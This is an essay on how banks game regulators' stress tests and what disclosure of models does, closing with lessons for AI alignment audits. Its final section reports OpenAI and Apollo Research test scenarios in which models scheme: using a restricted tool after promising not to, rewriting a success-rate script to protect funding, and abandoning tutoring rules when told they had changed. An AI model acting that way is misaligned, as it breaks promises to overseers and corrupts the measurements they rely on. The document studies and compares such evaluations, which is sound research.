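Barr cites this case as a warning about ossification, and there is good evidence for that. There is much weaker evidence that the two companies gamed the test. Frame and colleagues say that a fully published model would have allowed the companies to take on risks that the model measured poorly, but they do not test whether this happened.

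Some of the study's results suggest that the companies mostly did not exploit OFHEO's model. The model ignored credit scores and missing proof of income, so a company exploiting it would have bought loans from borrowers with low scores and little paperwork. If the companies had done this on a large scale, adding those two factors to the model should have improved its forecasts a lot. It made no significant difference, whereas adding local unemployment and county house prices helped most. The tenth-percentile credit score on new loans fell only from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. Loans without full paperwork grew to roughly 10 per cent of the total, though part of that rise may reflect better record-keeping. The study leaves out the quarter of the business that was not in 30-year fixed-rate loans, where the companies may have behaved differently.

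The companies also had little to gain from gaming the stress test. Freddie Mac's capital requirement under the test stayed below 2 per cent of assets from 2003 to 2007, while a separate fixed minimum required it to hold between 3 and 4.5 per cent. Lowering the test's requirement would not have reduced the capital the company had to hold.

Some of Fannie Mae's apparent strength came from bad accounting, which no stress test would have fixed. In 2005 OFHEO made the company correct its accounts, and the corrected figures put its capital below the fixed minimum in 2002 and 2003.

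Publication probably helped freeze the model, since any material change required another round of notice and comment. But OFHEO was also weak. It depended on Congress for its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, so it might have left a secret model unchanged too. The Federal Reserve is in a stronger position because it funds itself.

Money and Banking's *Ensuring stress tests remain effective* (2018) argues that publishing the scenario too early encouraged Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to game their test, but that publishing the Federal Reserve's models is unlikely to do harm, because the models change slowly and banks can learn a lot about them from past tests. The work of Frame and colleagues gives little support to the claim about the two companies. The claim that banks can learn from past tests is better supported, and American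 banks had been doing so for years.

### Hedges against an imaginary recession

In the late 2010s, some large US banks bought what Barr calls macro hedges, contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the stress scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession was extremely unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

Suppose the invented bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets spends $15 million on a three-month contract that pays out $2 billion if share prices halve. If the test counts the whole payout, the bank's projected fall in capital shrinks by 0.4 percentage points and its buffer drops from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. In a real recession, share prices might take a year to halve. The first contract would expire worthless, and by then a new one might cost $500 million because everyone would expect prices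 to keep falling. Barr objects that the banks could not have afforded to keep renewing their hedges as the economy got worse.

A three-year contract would have given the banks real protection, but it would have cost far more. Their short hedges gamed the test, which assumes a bank's holdings stay the same for nine quarters and so treated the hedges as if they would last that long.

Banks could hedge without seeing the Federal Reserve's models, which were secret at the time, because they could count on next year's scenario being another deep recession with a stock market crash. According to Barr, supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges. He names no banks and gives no total, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Still, this is the clearest American case of banks changing a stress test result without changing the risk.

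The hedges resemble window dressing, in which a firm improves its figures for a measurement date and then reverses the change. Stress tests give banks an opportunity to do this because the tests start from a balance sheet on a date known in advance. Since 2020, the American buffer has depended on how far a bank's ratio falls and not on where it starts, so a bank gains nothing by delaying a share repurchase until just after the test date. It would still gain by moving risky trading positions off its books for that date, because the projected fall in its ratio would be smaller.

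Banks have also used options that the rules gave them. In the early years of the annual test, a bank could improve its chances of passing by projecting that it would shrink during the test's hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve stopped allowing this in 2014, as Tarullo (2024), then the governor in charge of supervision, recounts in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*.

A bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion of assets can volunteer for the test in years when it does not have to take it. Tarullo presumes that the Board allowed this so that such banks could escape a high buffer sooner. The option is useful mainly to banks that expect their buffer to fall. A bank with a buffer of 3.4 per cent will volunteer if it expects 2.8 per cent this year and wait if it expects 3.8 per cent. Even if results varied at random, banks that used the option well would have lower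 average requirements than banks that had to take every test.

### A secret test that banks could predict

Tarullo writes that banks, and to a lesser extent outside analysts, could work out more and more about the Federal Reserve's secret models from the losses it published for each type of loan.

*Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compares projected losses by loan type for the 18 banks that took part in the 2012, 2013 and 2014 tests. The correlation between losses in consecutive years was 0.96 for 2012–13 and 0.99 for 2013–14.

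Those figures overstate how predictable the results were, because a huge bank loses more dollars than a small one every year, whatever the model. Loss rates, the share of each loan book that a bank would lose, remove the effect of size. Their correlation was 0.58 for 2012–13 and 0.74 for 2013–14. Leaving out one odd result, a projected loss of almost half of Goldman Sachs's small book of company loans, raises these correlations to 0.84 and 0.90. So the results were still quite predictable, and they became more so over time.

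More surprisingly, they found that the Federal Reserve's adverse and severely adverse scenarios for 2014 differed mainly in severity. Each was made up of 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so one scenario could have hurt mortgages most and the other company loans. Instead, when each bank's losses by loan type in one scenario were plotted against those in the other, they lay almost on a straight line. For Bank of America, losses on every type of loan were a little more than 25 per cent higher in the severely adverse scenario.

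Investors seem not to have learned much either. The day after the 2014 results came out, the banks' share prices showed no significant relationship to their projected loss rates. This is weak evidence because the sample included only 17 banks and the Federal Reserve announced its decisions on their capital plans at the same time.

None of this proves that banks were gaming the test. Loan books change slowly, and so did the scenarios and the models, so an honest process would also produce similar results. Glasserman and Tangirala worry that a bank that can predict its result can tune its business to the hurdle and build up risks that are harder to detect. Such a bank can also hold less spare capital, and there is some evidence of this. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) describes work by Gallardo and colleagues (2016) in which the more sophisticated banks managed their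 spare capital more aggressively as the Federal Reserve's results became more stable.

### European banks' own models

Niepmann and Stebunovs, two Federal Reserve economists, studied a simpler way for a bank to improve its result in the EU-wide test, by changing its own credit model but not its loans.

They could not see the banks' models, but the EBA publishes the scenario and each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan and year. They used this data to estimate how strongly each bank's projected losses responded to growth, unemployment and inflation. They did this separately for the 2014 and 2016 tests, which gave them an approximate old and new model for every bank. They could then calculate the losses a bank would have projected under the 2016 scenario, with the same loans, if it had used its 2014 model.

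Niepmann and Stebunovs compared about 50 banks' results in the 2014 and 2016 stress tests. The banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario were usually those whose model changes reduced projected losses most, even after allowing for changes in the riskiness of their loans. Suppose a bank's old model projects losses of €4 billion in the 2014 scenario and €5 billion in the 2016 one, while its new model projects €4.2 billion in the 2016 scenario. The change of scenario would have added €1 billion, and the change of model removed €0.8 billion. If banks had kept their 2014 models, the average bank's projected losses in the 2016 test would have been higher by 1.7 per cent of its CET1 capital. For the ten banks that gained most, the figure was 15 per cent.

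The 15 per cent figure covers only the ten largest gains among 50 banks, which would be large even if banks had changed their models at random. If both figures are simple averages, the new models must have raised losses at the other 40 or so banks by about 1.6 per cent of capital. The model changes also brought banks closer together, and the models as a group predicted loan losses no worse in 2016 than in 2014, perhaps slightly better, which would not have happened if banks had generally loosened their models.

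Investors' reactions support the suspicion that banks gamed the test. After the 2016 results, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had cut their projected losses more, and so did the price of insurance against those banks defaulting. If investors had believed the loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. They seem to have concluded that supervisors would require less capital from these banks, which is good for shareholders and bad for lenders to the bank. In *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests*, a summary for general readers, Niepmann and Stebunovs say outright that some banks manipulated the results.

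Christoffer Kok of the ECB was less sure. In *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, Kok (2018) repeated the analysis with the ECB's data and got the main result, that each extra €1 of loss from the scenario was associated with a reduction of about 64 cents from the model. He then ran four regressions on the figures that banks submitted before supervisors challenged them, which outsiders do not have. In two of them the effect was larger and statistically significant, as one would expect if banks bias their figures in their own favour and supervisors correct part of the bias. In the other two it was smaller and not statistically significant.

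The result did not hold up when Kok changed the method. He allowed for innocent shifts in a bank's basic level of losses and looked only for changes in how strongly its losses responded to the economy. He then tried six sets of economic variables. The effect was negative and weakly significant with the original set, but insignificant or positive with the other five.

Kok also objected that the estimated models are not independent of the scenarios. This matters because an error in estimating a bank's old model can create the pattern by itself. Suppose a bank never changed its model and would have projected €4 billion of losses in both scenarios, but the researchers wrongly estimate that the old model would have projected €5 billion in the 2016 one. They would then conclude that the scenario added €1 billion of losses and that the bank changed its model to remove €1 billion. Kok said he had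 sympathy for the finding but doubted that the draft could support strong conclusions. Niepmann and Stebunovs published a later version in the Journal of Banking and Finance in 2024.

Better evidence that banks' own models understate risk comes from actual defaults, though under ordinary capital requirements rather than stress tests. Niepmann and Stebunovs summarise a study by Behn and colleagues (2016) of German banks, some of which had begun to use their own models to set risk weights. The loans made under the new approach had lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often and lost more money. Studies of stress tests rarely have actual outcomes to compare with the models.

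### Responses that supervisors wanted

Stress tests are meant to change banks' behavior in some ways, such as by leading them to hold more capital. The average common equity ratio of the banks in the US test rose from 4.9 per cent in early 2009 to 12.3 per cent at the end of 2018, according to Federal Reserve estimates that Tarullo quotes. Lower risk weights could explain some of that rise, but much of it came from an increase in common equity, which the Federal Reserve puts at over $1 trillion for these banks since 2009. Shahhosseini, in *Capital Requirements and Banks' Behavior*, used the rule that selects banks for the test to separate the test's effect from other changes, and found that banks met their higher ratios by issuing equity.

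The tests also forced banks to learn about their own risks. During the first test, in 2009, many of the largest US banks needed days to calculate how much they could lose if a single important trading partner failed. The Federal Reserve used to be able to block payouts over poor planning, which gave managers a strong reason to fix such problems.

Tested banks also lent less to relatively risky borrowers, according to research by Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018) cited by Gandhi and Purnanandam. An article summarised in Brattle's *Suzanne Steele Authors Article on Stress Testing and Bank Business Patterns* compared otherwise similar banks just above and just below the size thresholds for the American test. The tested banks cut their risk, but their lending became more concentrated as they moved out of riskier kinds of loans. Turning away risky borrowers makes a bank safer, but it hurts those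 borrowers, and a less varied loan book is a new risk.

For Europe, Kok presented early results from work with Carola Müller and Cosimo Pancaro comparing tested and untested banks before and after the 2016 test. New defaults fell more at the tested banks. This held with a closer comparison group, banks that had taken the test in 2014 but not in 2016. A bank cannot easily reduce actual defaults by adjusting a model. The tested banks' own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default also fell relative to those of untested banks, but that difference was not significant with the closer group.

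All this is evidence that tested banks became safer in the ways the test measures. It is less clear that the banks with good results are the safe ones. Acharya, Engle and Pierret compared the capital needs implied by stress tests with those from a simple method based on market data. The stress tests' ranking of the banks matched what later happened in a crisis less closely than the simple method's ranking did.

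### Banks that became more alike

The most troubling American evidence concerns risks that the test does not measure. *United They Fall* (Gandhi and Purnanandam, 2023) starts from a theory in which a bank can hold two kinds of asset, each with some risk that the regulator's model captures and some that it misses. Without the test, a bank considers all its risks and spreads them. A bank that must pass the test gives more weight to the measured risks, so it chooses assets that do well on those. If many banks do this, they end up holding similar assets.

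They tested the theory with share prices. After removing the movements of the whole stock market, they calculated how closely the shares of each pair of banks moved together. The average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.10 from 1987 to 2008, and between 0.10 and 0.15 from 2009 to 2013. It rose to about 0.40 by the end of 2019, much higher than during the financial crisis. Insurers and other financial companies followed the same trend as banks until 2013 but did not share the later rise.

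The tests may explain only part of the increase in correlation. After allowing for size and debt, the correlation among tested banks rose by 0.08 to 0.10 more than among untested banks, roughly a third of the total increase. Banks that failed a test had the strongest reason to change, and after failing, their shares moved more like those of other tested banks. Other new rules and the Federal Reserve's bond-buying affected many banks at once, but it is hard to see why they would affect a particular bank just after it failed.

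Banks would also look more alike if they all sold their worst loans, so similarity doesn't prove gaming. Gandhi and Purnanandam therefore built a measure of risk unrelated to the variables in the stress scenarios. After 2013, tested banks' exposure to this risk rose relative to that of untested banks. This is close to what we would expect if banks managed to the test, and the evidence comes from market prices rather than the banks' or the supervisor's models.

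Banks also became more alike while the models were secret. Until 2018, US banks with more than $10 billion of assets had to take a test, but most of the smaller ones ran it themselves on a common scenario, without the Federal Reserve's equations, and they converged too. Publishing the model might make a monoculture worse, but the banks had already begun to converge with only the scenario and the results to go on.

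### What publication might change

No one can yet say how much publishing the equations will add to this, because they have been public only since October 2025. The 2026 test provides little evidence, because banks had about two months between the publication of the models and the date of the balance sheets tested, and the results did not change their buffers. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) also says the staff generally used the 2025 versions of the models.

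The Board and its critics expect similar behaviour from banks but disagree about whether it is good. The Board argues that publication will help banks understand how much capital a business line requires before they invest in it or expand it. Barr expects banks to grow wherever the model sets capital requirements too low. A bank that compares capital charges and moves towards the lower ones fits both descriptions. The move makes the bank safer if the model is right about the new business. Otherwise, the bank has done what the invented bank did with its instalment loans, perhaps without knowing it.

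Mortgages would be a good place to check whether banks manage to the test. The revised model ignores regional differences, so it projects no higher losses on lending in a city where house prices swing wildly than in a stable one. Most US lenders must report where their mortgages are. If tested banks shift their lending towards the volatile places over the next few years and untested banks do not, the most likely explanation is that the tested banks are responding to the model.

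## How much should a tester reveal, in theory?

Economists have also studied gaming in theory. They ask what a bank would do if it chose whatever was most profitable, and what a supervisor who knew this should reveal. Publishing a model and hiding it lead banks to make different kinds of bad decisions, and the hypothetical bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets can make both.

### A bad loan made and a good loan refused

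Suppose the supervisor publishes its equations, and they underestimate losses on one class of loans. In the severe scenario these loans would lose 8 per cent, but the model projects 5 per cent. The bank knows its borrowers well enough to suspect the error. It sells $50 billion of company loans, whose losses the model projects correctly, and buys $50 billion of the underestimated loans, which pay more interest because they are riskier.

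| $ billion | Loss the model projects | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion of company loans (6% in both) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| $50 billion of mispriced loans (5% and 8%) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| **Change after the swap** | **−0.5** | **+1.0** |

The swap hides $1.5 billion of losses, or 0.3 percentage points of the CET1 ratio. The bank's stress capital buffer falls from 3.4 to 3.3 per cent when it should have risen to 3.6. If the bank held only the required 7.8 per cent and the recession came, its ratio would fall to 4.2 per cent, below the 4.5 per cent minimum.

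Now suppose the equations are secret, and the bank is considering a different class of loans that would lose only 4 per cent. The model also projects 4 per cent, but the bank can't see that and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the model projects 10. If it did, $50 billion of these loans would require an extra $3 billion of capital. If capital costs the bank 10 per cent a year, the expected cost is a third of $300 million, or $100 million a year. The loans would earn only $80 million a year more than the government bonds the bank holds now, so it keeps the bonds. The borrowers were sound and the supervisor had no objection to them, but they have to find another lender or go without.

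### When secrecy wins

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) weighs these two costs against each other in a formal model. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate, which stands for the output of its stress test model. The bank always wants the risky asset because it does not bear all of society's losses if things go wrong, but society benefits only if the asset would do well enough in a crisis. If the regulator's estimate is below a pass mark, the bank has to give up the risky asset and also suffers a private loss, such as a fall in its share price.

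Let p be the bank's own estimate of its chance of passing. It takes the risky asset if:

p × gain from passing ≥ (1 − p) × cost of failing

which is the same as:

p ≥ cost of failing ÷ (gain from passing + cost of failing)

The invented bank would gain $80 million if the model treated the sound loans fairly and lose $220 million if it did not. To break even on average, it has to be at least 73 per cent sure of fair treatment (220 ÷ 300), but it is only 67 per cent sure.

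If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether an asset will pass (p is either 0 or 1), so its own knowledge of the asset's quality doesn't affect its decision. The bank buys everything that passes, including assets it knows to be bad. If the estimate is secret, the bank also considers what it knows about the asset, because a bad asset is more likely to fail the test.

With a fixed pass mark, either secrecy or disclosure can be better, depending on whether secrecy makes the bank slightly cautious or far too cautious. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can choose the pass mark, keeping the estimate fully secret is always better than revealing it in full, because the regulator can correct excessive caution by making the test easier. Suppose an easier test raises the bank's chance of passing from 67 to 80 per cent with the sound loans and from 40 to 55 per cent with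 some bad ones. The bank now makes the sound loans and still refuses the bad ones.

This stops working when banks differ a lot and the regulator must use one pass mark for all of them. A second bank with the same gain but a cost of failing of only $40 million needs to be only 33 per cent sure of passing, so it takes the bad loans under either test. In the extreme case, half the banks don't mind failing and the other half are so afraid of it that they never take the risky asset if the test is secret. Secrecy then doesn't restrain the first half and prevents all useful lending by the second. Publication is better in this case, provided the regulator's model is good enough for lending guided by it to be worth having.

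American practice seems closer to this exception than to the main result. The Federal Reserve applies one formula to credit card lenders, trading firms and the US arms of foreign banks, and it can't easily soften the test for only the cautious banks. How different banks have to be before publication is better depends on numbers that Leitner and Williams do not try to estimate. Banks also no longer simply pass or fail.

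In Leitner and Williams's model, the best pass mark can be lower when the Federal Reserve publishes its models. Some policymakers had thought that publication would force it to raise minimum capital requirements substantially to make up for gaming. The pass mark can be lower because, if banks hardly mind failing, a secret test has to be very hard to discourage them from taking bad risks, and it then prevents a lot of good lending too.

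Two of their examples come from outside banking. A board of directors might do better to keep its opinions to itself while the chief executive works on a strategic plan, and then reject the plan if it looks poor. Similarly, a wealthy investor might do better not to tell a financial adviser what they think of a new strategy, and to replace the adviser if the recommendation is too risky. In both cases, the person being judged knows more than the judge and is more willing to take risks.

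### Revealing part of the model

A regulator can also reveal only some of what its model shows. For example, it could promise to announce when the model rates an asset very highly and otherwise stay silent. Leitner and Williams call such an announcement a green light in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a Duke University summary for general readers. The main benefit is that a bank that hears nothing infers that the model's estimate is fairly low and becomes more careful. The drawback is that a bank will buy any asset that gets the green light, even if its own information suggests it shouldn't.

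In the published article, Leitner and Williams (2023) show that even if the regulator can adjust the pass mark, some disclosure can be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly. For banks that badly want to avoid failing, the regulator only needs to make the test easy and disclose nothing.

Partial disclosure depends on the regulator keeping its word. Once the regulator has seen a high estimate, it would rather stay silent, since silence makes the bank more careful. If banks expect this, they no longer learn anything from its silence. Leitner and Williams think a regulator can make a credible commitment when it repeats the test every year.

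A vague statement can also guide a bank better than a precise one. Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, studies a financial auditor who has to approve the value a manager puts on an asset, and applies the same reasoning to stress tests. The auditor has a preferred value and accepts anything within 1 of it, while the manager wants the highest value that will be accepted. If the auditor tells the manager that her preferred value is 2, the manager reports 3. If she says only that it lies between 1 and 3, a report of 2 is certain to be accepted, while a report of 2.5 has a 75 per cent chance and so is worth 1.875 on average. The manager therefore reports 2, the auditor's preferred value.

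This works for a single negotiation, but banks take the stress test repeatedly. A bank that gets a vague answer every year can combine the answers to narrow the range, much as banks learned about the Federal Reserve's secret models from the results it published. Matsuno's manager also has no private information, but a bank knows its loans better than anyone.

All this theory assumes a regulator that wants what is good for society. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a law article about automated decisions, drops that assumption. It argues that the people who run a decision system may warn about gaming to protect their own interests, so others should not accept the warning without question. Disclosure is one of the main ways to check whether the warning is self-serving, and it may be justified even when gaming is a real danger. The Federal Reserve might only want to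 avoid embarrassment over a bad equation. An AI developer that runs its own audit has much more to gain from secrecy.

### Model monoculture

A model monoculture, in which many firms rely on one model and so share its blind spots, can do more damage than a single bank gaming the test.

Suppose there are 20 banks like the invented one, and each relies on its own model. Each model underestimates losses on a different class of loans by 3 percentage points, and each bank puts $50 billion into the class its model underestimates. If one class goes bad, one bank loses $1.5 billion more than it expected. Now suppose all 20 banks rely on the same published model. They put a combined $1 trillion into the same class, and when it goes bad, each bank's unexpected loss is still $1.5 billion, but all 20 banks take that loss at once, for a total of $30 billion.

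The crowding can also make the loans worse. To place $1 trillion in one class, banks have to cut interest rates or accept weaker borrowers. This might raise the true loss rate from 8 per cent to 10, adding $20 billion in losses. In the crisis the banks would all want to sell the same loans, and few buyers would be left. A supervisor who compared the banks beforehand would notice nothing odd, because they would all be projecting 5 per cent. This is one reason Barr fears that a monoculture would weaken the Federal Reserve's ability to understand growing risks.

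None of the 20 banks has to be cynical, because a bank that trusts the Federal Reserve's equations will buy the same loans as one that exploits them.

Leitner and Williams expect some crowding even without full publication. If the regulator publishes projected losses for a few sample portfolios, as the Federal Reserve began to do in 2019, banks can predict the result for those portfolios. They will then hold too much of them and too little of whatever is specific to their own business.

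It is less clear whether publication makes banks neglect their own models. Leitner and Williams find that a bank that has to pay to learn its true risks will do so only when the regulator's estimate is secret. But a bank facing a secret test might instead spend the money on a cheaper model built only to predict the result, and publication would then save a pointless expense.

### Publishing the results

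Publishing the results raises a different problem, because their main audience is investors, who decide whether to trade with a bank. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) shows that disclosure can stop banks from sharing risks, but that some disclosure may be needed for any risk sharing to happen.

In an invented example, ten banks each need to raise $10 billion by selling loans. Seven have loans worth $12 billion each and three have loans worth $6 billion each, but only the supervisor knows which are which. Investors pay each bank the average value, $10.2 billion, and all ten survive. If the supervisor publishes the results, the three weak banks can raise only $6 billion each and fail.

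In a worse year, five banks are strong and five are weak. Their loans are worth $9 billion on average, so if the supervisor reveals nothing, none of them can raise enough. Full disclosure saves the five strong banks. But if the supervisor names only three of the weak ones, the other seven average $10.3 billion, and all of them survive.

In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein and Leitner concluded that a supervisor should disclose nothing in normal times and part of its results in bad times. That fits the decision to publish in 2009 better than the current practice of publishing every bank's result every year. But in the example, the supervisor knowingly lets two weak banks pass as sound, which few officials could defend afterwards.

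### Scenarios as questions

The choice of scenario determines what a supervisor can learn at all. Parlatore and Philippon (2019), in *Designing Stress Scenarios*, treat a scenario as a question about risks that the supervisor cannot see. In simplified form:

reported loss = (exposure to unemployment × rise in unemployment) + (exposure to interest rates × rise in rates) + error

Suppose a stress scenario raises unemployment by 4 points and interest rates by 2, and a bank reports a loss of $12 billion. The bank might lose $3 billion for every point of unemployment and nothing from higher rates, $6 billion for every point on rates and nothing from unemployment, or something in between. To tell these possibilities apart, the supervisor has to ask another question, such as what would happen if only rates rose.

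A harsher test is not always more informative. A more extreme scenario reveals an exposure more clearly, but banks also find it harder to estimate their losses in conditions they have never seen. Parlatore and Philippon assume that the error grows faster than the signal. With a single risk and the settings they use for most of their numerical examples, a shock of half a standard deviation removes 18 per cent of the supervisor's uncertainty (measured as variance). The reduction peaks at 35 per cent with a shock of about 1.3 standard deviations and falls to 24 per cent with a shock of 3. The exact figures depend on the assumed error.

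The best question also depends on what the supervisor can do with the answer. If it can only tell the bank to hold more capital, the $12 billion total is nearly all it needs. If it can order the bank to cut its interest rate risk, it needs to know how much of the $12 billion comes from rates, because an unnecessary order would disrupt good business. The published version, Parlatore and Philippon (2025), fitted the model to data and found that information was particularly valuable for targeted interventions like this, compared with broad capital requirements. So the Federal Reserve's single recession scenario is reasonable for setting a capital buffer, but it is poorly suited to finding which bank has a dangerous bond portfolio.

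The supervisor also learns more from risks that banks share. If banks have similar exposures to property, each bank's answer contains information about the others, so the scenario should put more weight on property.

In this theory, banks answer as well as they can and do not change their exposures in anticipation of particular questions. Parlatore and Philippon listed gaming of the test as future work in slides from 2020.

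### Three middle courses

Supervisors have ways to be more open than a secret test without giving banks everything in advance. Three of them deal with different problems:

| | Stops hedges aimed at the scenario? | Stops the bank buying the mispriced loans? | Removes the fear of an unseen model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish the method, draw the scenario late** | Yes, if banks can't guess the scenario | No | Mostly |
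| **Use several scenarios and count the worst** | Largely | No | No, unless the model is public too |
| **Publish after use** | Yes, if the next scenario is different | Only if the equations change before the next test | Partly |

The European test is close to the first option. A bank that has the method can test itself against a range of recessions, so it doesn't need to refuse sound loans out of fear. But choosing the scenario late doesn't help with mispriced loans if the published equations underestimate their losses in every recession.

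Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* suggests that the authorities can keep banks as resilient as they want by adjusting the scenarios. That is right for the banking system as a whole. If gaming hides losses worth 0.3 points of the capital ratio at many banks, a harsher scenario can add 0.3 points to every bank's requirement. But the banks that had not bought the mispriced loans would then hold too much capital, and would have one more reason to buy them.

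Counting only the worst result across several scenarios works best against bets on one variable. Suppose the invented bank's ratio would fall by 2.8 points whether interest rates rise or fall. If the bank buys a lot of long-term bonds, it loses only 2.0 points when rates fall but 3.6 when they rise. A test with only falling rates would therefore give it a lower buffer for making the bet. If the test also includes rising rates and counts the worse result, the bet raises the buffer, so the bank gets the lowest buffer by not betting, which is what the supervisor wants.

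Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Market Shock Scenarios*, warn that a single scenario could miss vulnerabilities, and propose a way to capture as much risk as possible with a fairly small set. For bottom-up tests, Parlatore and Philippon assume that banks answer each question less precisely when there are more questions. Using the worst of several results also raises requirements, because it is higher on average than any one result. If each of two results is equally likely to be 2.5 or 3.5, independently of the other, each averages 3.0 but the worse one averages 3.25. To keep requirements from rising, a supervisor has to make each scenario slightly milder. Changing the scenarios doesn't help with the mispriced loans, because the same faulty equation produces the projected loss in every scenario.

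Publishing after use works better for scenarios than for models. Releasing last year's scenario does no harm if this year's is really different, and AI auditors could likewise publish held-out scenarios after using them. A model's equations stay mostly the same from year to year, so publishing the Federal Reserve's 2025 models the day after that year's results would have given the banks most of the 2026 model.

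A supervisor could get round this by replacing some equations every year. If it replaced a third of them at random, the equation that favoured the mispriced loans would have about a 30 per cent chance of surviving three more tests, which might deter a bank from making five-year loans. But the results would then jump for reasons unrelated to the banks' risks, and banks have gone to court over that volatility. Leitner and Williams leave open how much a regulator should disclose over time as it updates its models.

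## What would common alignment audit scenarios look like?

The main AI developers already run similar audits, and two of them have run their own tests on each other's models. The developers have not agreed on who should write common scenarios, run them and score the transcripts. Bank supervisors had to settle the same questions, and some people working on AI governance have looked to them for guidance.

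### Earlier comparisons with banking

Judge emphasizes the unusual conditions of the first American stress test. In early 2009, regulators could base the scenario on the crisis they were already in. Judge also considers the Treasury's rescue money critical to the test's credibility. Congress had already approved $700 billion for the rescue.

An AI tester can report a failure more easily before a model's release than after it. If a model fails an audit before release, the developer can delay it, and customers keep what they had. If a model that millions of people already use at work fails, someone has to withdraw or repair it, and a tester who fears the disruption may soften the finding. The closest equivalent to the Treasury's backup capital for banks would be an older, trusted model kept ready to take over.

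Judge's study is part of a Microsoft project on eight fields, including aviation, medicines and nuclear energy. Microsoft's policy staff had hoped one of them would supply a template. In the company's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy in its Office of Responsible AI, recalls that the day after their workshop the team agreed that none of the eight applied perfectly.

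The overview of the project that includes Judge's study places bank stress testing among the more adaptive regimes, in which testers may use results more to learn about risk than to trigger enforcement. This describes the European test much better than the American one, so anyone who recommends bank stress tests as a model for AI should say which test they mean.

Craig Deckard expects standard methods to do the most to expand testing, because small organisations could then use tests they could not have designed themselves (published by Microsoft in the last episode of the series). She also wants people to test whole products, since a model's risks depend on what surrounds it. Both aims are sensible, but they conflict because a realistic test gives each model its own instructions and tools instead of a standard set.

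Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent from finance. Before 2008, banks that issued mortgage-backed securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies helped the banks design securities that would earn high ratings. An AI auditor would have the same conflict of interest if the developer chose it, paid it and consulted it about how to pass.

Several proposals from 2026 use a different financial institution as a model: FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. The industry funds it and a government agency oversees it. A contributor to Lawfare proposed a similar body for AI in April, Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed it in July. Under Hassabis's plan, as described by Claims Journal (2026), independent experts would review models, and the body would write test protocols with government agencies and national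 laboratories. If every developer paid into one fund, an auditor would not lose income by giving one a bad result. This would remove part of the rating agencies' problem, although the industry as a whole would still pay the auditors.

Hassabis's examples of what to test are cybersecurity and biological threats, where the tester checks whether a model can do something dangerous. An alignment auditor tests what the model does when it has a reason to misbehave, which is harder to standardise. The proposals contain little about either kind of measurement. The Institute for Security and Technology complained in June that OpenAI's framework was far more specific about overriding state laws than about the measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing.

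### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Both companies switched off some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) published results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 next to those for four of its own models, and warned that the comparison was not exact.

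The part closest to a common alignment audit was a set of 13 situations that OpenAI designed with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. In one, a supervisor gives the model access to a restricted tool only if it promises not to use it, and the model then finds that using the tool would give a much better result. In another, the model has to rewrite a script that measures a success rate, knowing that its research funding depends on the rate staying low. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times per model, counted how often the model schemed, and averaged the 13 rates. Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest averages.

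An average over so few situations can mislead. Suppose one model schemes in 65 per cent of runs in a single situation and never in the other 12, while another schemes in 5 per cent of runs in all 13. Both average 5 per cent, but the first has one serious flaw that its developer can look for, while the second is slightly unreliable in every situation. OpenAI therefore also counted the situations in which each model's rate was zero, below 5 per cent and below 50 per cent.

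The origin of the scenarios can also bias a comparison. OpenAI's staff had developed nearly all 13 by looking for situations in which the company's own smaller models failed. For example, two models might each fail on 10 per cent of all possible prompts, but not always the same ones. If a tester tries 1,000 prompts on model A and gives both models the 100 that it failed, model A will fail all of them and model B only about ten, although neither is safer. OpenAI expected the Claude models to benefit from this effect in a different test, which replayed conversations that human testers had used to trick OpenAI's models, and they did do well. In the scheming test, however, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

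Even with a fair sample of scenarios, auditors must decide how many of each kind to include. OpenAI told models to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer, then had a simulated user try to talk them out of it. The two best models failed in different ways. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as references to a programme director or an urgent exam, but often accepted a claim that the rules had just changed. OpenAI's o3 did the reverse. Including more appeals to authority would therefore favour Sonnet 4, while including more claimed rule changes would favour o3. Bank supervisors face a milder version of this problem when they decide whether commercial property or share prices should fall further in a scenario.

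Small details of how the tests were set up and graded also mattered. Opus 4 schemed more often when OpenAI let it reason at length before answering. OpenAI left out one type of test because the two companies use different structures for developers' instructions to a model. In one test of resistance to manipulative prompts, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader.

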